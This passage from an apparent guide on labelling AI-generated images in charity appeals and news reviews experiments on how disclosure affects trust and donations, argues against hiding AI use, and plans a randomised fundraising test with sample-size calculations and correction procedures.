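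The same problem affects a more striking claim in the study, that AI pictures raise demand by about 10 points among readers who misjudge where the picture came from. In that group, everyone who saw the AI picture thought it was real and everyone who saw the photograph thought it was AI, so the comparison is again between readers who believed their picture was real and readers who didn't. Among readers with the same belief, there was no systematic difference in demand between those who saw the AI picture and those who saw the photograph, so the study doesn't show that an unnoticed AI picture attracts subscribers.

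Adena and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of readers' beliefs about the picture by using only the differences in belief that the randomly assigned labels had caused. The estimate for newsletter demand was negative but too imprecise to be useful. Readers whom the label had convinced rated the site's quality lower. This result assumes that the label affected their opinion only by changing what they believed about the picture, but one reader wrote that the label under the photo had made them think AI had written the whole article.

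Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, tested how 1,171 people responded to different reasons for using synthetic news pictures. They responded better when the news organisation said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave no reason. But they trusted the organisation less under every kind of disclosure than when it used real photographs.

The effect of labels on wider opinions seems to be small. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) drew a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, which is much better than the volunteers most such studies use. Everyone read an illustrated article about a universal basic income, and half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale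 and made readers less interested in the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation. Readers who had first learned what generative AI is reacted less strongly to the label.

Using AI-generated images may reduce support for a cause when realistic pictures are central to the message. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports this effect when people suspect that the images are artificial. In one of its experiments, 1,494 Americans read a call to action alone, with a realistic picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, or with the same picture and an AI label. As in the newsletter experiment, people who became suspicious without a label may already have differed from the others. The finding is still a warning for projects like *This Climate Does Not Exist*, whose makers hoped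 that realistic pictures of floods would move people to act.

### How labels affect the pictures without them

Labelling some pictures may lead people to trust the unlabelled ones more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on credibility warnings in which people found unlabelled items more believable, even after researchers had explained how the labelling worked. AI labels had similar side effects in the experiments on German Instagram users and on true and false claims.

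When a charity labels synthetic pictures, people may trust its unlabelled pictures more than if it had labelled none. That trust is deserved if the unlabelled pictures are all honest photographs, but not if some are synthetic, whether the charity forgot to label them or they came from a stock library without a label. A charity should check the pictures it has already published before it starts labelling.

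It could also label its photographs, for example with the photographer's name, the place and the date. Mitrevska and colleagues recommend labelling human-made images as well as AI-generated ones. In their laboratory study of 30 people, brain responses to AI-generated and real faces were much the same, but they changed with the label. Viewers would therefore find it hard to notice when a label is wrong. They may also doubt a photograph that carries a credit, since adding one reduced false suspicion of the protest photograph by only about four points.

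### Why the results differ

Disclosing that a picture is AI-generated most reliably lowers people's judgements of the picture or the message. Appeals seemed less credible in all three of Baek's experiments, and the article on basic income seemed less accurate. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, by Long and Xiao, disclosure lowered opinions of the picture more than impressions of the person in it. Effects on behaviour vary more, perhaps because the picture matters more to some decisions than to others. A child's face may be the main reason someone gives to an appeal, whereas someone may sign up for a newsletter because the article was good and hardly think about the picture.

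Experiments also differ in what they compare labelled AI pictures with. A charity deciding how to illustrate an appeal needs to know how a labelled AI picture compares with a drawing, a real photograph or no picture. It doesn't need a comparison with an identical unlabelled picture that donors take for a photograph, because publishing that would usually be deceptive.

It also matters how many people notice the label. Labels in small type under a news photograph may have little effect on average behaviour because so many readers miss them, so a small effect is not evidence in the labels' favour.

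Explanations seem to help when they show that someone besides the publisher benefits. Protecting a victim's privacy and saving money that will go to children both benefit others, but saving a newsroom's money doesn't. This would explain why Li and Lu's result on cost differs from that of Zhao and colleagues, but it is only a guess, because no experiment compared all these reasons. Even with a good reason, audiences don't necessarily respond as well as they do to a real photograph.

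Longer explanations are riskier. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed disclosures led news readers to check sources more often but to trust and subscribe less, even though they said they preferred the detail. One true sentence about the reason for using an AI-generated image, with a link to a longer account, seems a sensible compromise.

### The temptation to hide AI use

This evidence may lead publishers to conclude that they shouldn't disclose their use of AI. LeeYouk describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted somebody less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. LeeYouk also reports an interview with a creator of finance posts who had used AI to make pictures fit a magazine layout and hadn't told readers. The creator considered the changes minor and worried that an AI label would make people assume the whole post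 was generated and scroll past. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that Business Insider allowed its journalists to draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

A charity can be strongly tempted to leave an AI-generated picture unlabelled, as some invented figures show. Suppose an appeal would raise £100,000 without a label and £90,000 with one, but the charity would lose £80,000 in future gifts if somebody exposed the unlabelled picture. The charity could then expect to raise more by hiding the picture's origin whenever the chance of exposure was below one in eight (£10,000 ÷ £80,000). Small charities may well think their own chance of exposure is lower than that.

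But the extra £10,000 would come from people who would have given less, or nothing, if they had known about the picture. The charity would have obtained that money by misleading them, so it is odd to count its loss as a cost of honesty. The calculation also leaves out legal penalties and the damage to other charities, whose photographs donors might start to doubt.

In a donor survey described in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 55% said an appeal with AI-generated images would discourage them from giving if they knew that no member of staff had checked it for accuracy. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* found that most people trusted a news story less after a disclosure, but people also wanted to know how and why the newsroom had used AI. It argues for disclosing anyway, which seems right, since a charity that can't risk losing trust can use a picture that wasn't generated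 by AI.

### Planning a test

Suppose a housing charity wants to send its supporters a letter about illegal evictions, but the evicted families don't want their photographs published. The charity could use a photorealistic AI picture, with a label and the reason for using AI printed on it, or an illustrator's drawing. It wants to know which would bring in more donations. The figures that follow are invented.

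About 3% of supporters usually respond to a letter with a drawing. The charity decides that it would need to know if the AI picture reduced this to 2.5%, because that would mean losing one donor in six. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the pictures worked equally well, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Here the formula gives

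7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 16,800

so the charity needs about 33,600 supporters in all. It would expect about 504 gifts from one group and 420 from the other. The number needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller:

| Fall in response | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% to 2% | 3,800 |
| 3% to 2.5% | 16,800 |
| 3% to 2.75% | 70,100 |

A charity with 5,000 supporters can't get a useful result from this test alone. It could pool its results with similar charities that send the same two versions, or test only whether people understand the label, which takes far fewer participants.

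The plan would have six steps:

1. *Check both versions first.* The label has to be clear and the reason true, and people who have been evicted should approve both pictures. There should be no unlabelled version of the AI picture, however useful researchers might find it.
2. *Ask about 200 people outside the test what they think each picture shows.* If fewer than nine in ten realise that the family in the AI picture isn't real, the charity should improve the label and ask another 200. Otherwise, the picture may raise more money by misleading people.
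3. *Assign households at random.* A computer should do this, and everybody at one address should get the same version. Nothing else in the letter should differ. Social media is a poor place for the test, because the platform's software may show the two versions to different kinds of people.
4. *Write down the main measure and the decision before posting anything.* For example, the charity could count households that give within 30 days and choose the drawing unless the AI picture does clearly better.
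5. *Wait for the full 30 days.* Someone who checks every morning and stops as soon as the difference looks significant will find many false ones.
6. *Count the money, complaints and cancelled subscriptions too.* If 3% give an average of £40 and 2.5% give an average of £48, both versions raise £1.20 per letter.

Suppose 3% respond to the drawing and 2.8% to the AI picture. This difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the pictures work equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.16 percentage points in favour of the AI picture to 0.56 points in favour of the drawing, so the loss the charity was worried about is still possible. The charity would therefore use the drawing, under the rule it wrote down.

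Comparing two alternatives with the same drawing creates two chances of a false result. A cautious charity would use a 2.5% significance level for each comparison, which raises the number needed in each group to about 20,300. A single picture may also be unusually good or bad. Using three AI pictures and three matching drawings, assigned at random within the two groups, would make the comparison between AI and drawings depend less on one particular face.

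### Correcting or withdrawing a picture

A picture that tests well can still fail after publication, for example if a partner crops out the label or a former tenant notices that the bailiffs' uniforms are wrong. Before publishing, the charity should name someone who can have a picture taken down the same day without committee approval.

If the only problem is a missing or unclear label, a correction may be enough. The charity should replace the picture with a labelled copy everywhere it controls, ask partners to do the same, and tell the people who saw the first version. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) gives preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. Naming AI in the byline from the start didn't significantly affect an article's credibility, but revealing hidden AI use later damaged the credibility of both the article and its source. The experiment used news articles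 rather than charity appeals, and it didn't test whether publishers do better by disclosing hidden AI use themselves than by waiting for somebody else to reveal it. Still, a charity that finds an unlabelled picture has little to gain from waiting, since more people will see it every day.

When viewers take an illustration for a record of an event, the charity also has to explain what is true. If it sent the picture by post or email, it should send the explanation the same way, because most donors will never see a note on its website. It could write:

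> The family in the picture we sent you on 4 March isn't real. We made the picture with an image generator and should have labelled it. The evictions described in the letter did happen, and we have seen the court papers. If the picture affected your decision to give, we will return your gift.

Offering refunds may be expensive, but it is hard to justify keeping money that somebody gave because of a false impression the charity created. The message shouldn't include the unlabelled picture again.

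The charity should withdraw a picture if it resembles a real person who objects, could expose somebody, blames the wrong people for an abuse or insults the group it represents. A label can't fix any of these problems. It also can't be relied on to fix a serious factual error, since doctored photographs can change people's impressions of an event even with a warning attached.

Deleting the picture without comment is usually a mistake. Copies will remain, as they did when Santiago Barros made the IAbuelas account private, and people who find them will have no way to learn what happened. The charity should keep the picture's web page and replace the picture with a notice of what was wrong with it and when it was removed. If showing the picture would harm nobody, a small copy with "withdrawn" printed across it will help fact-checkers identify copies still in circulation.
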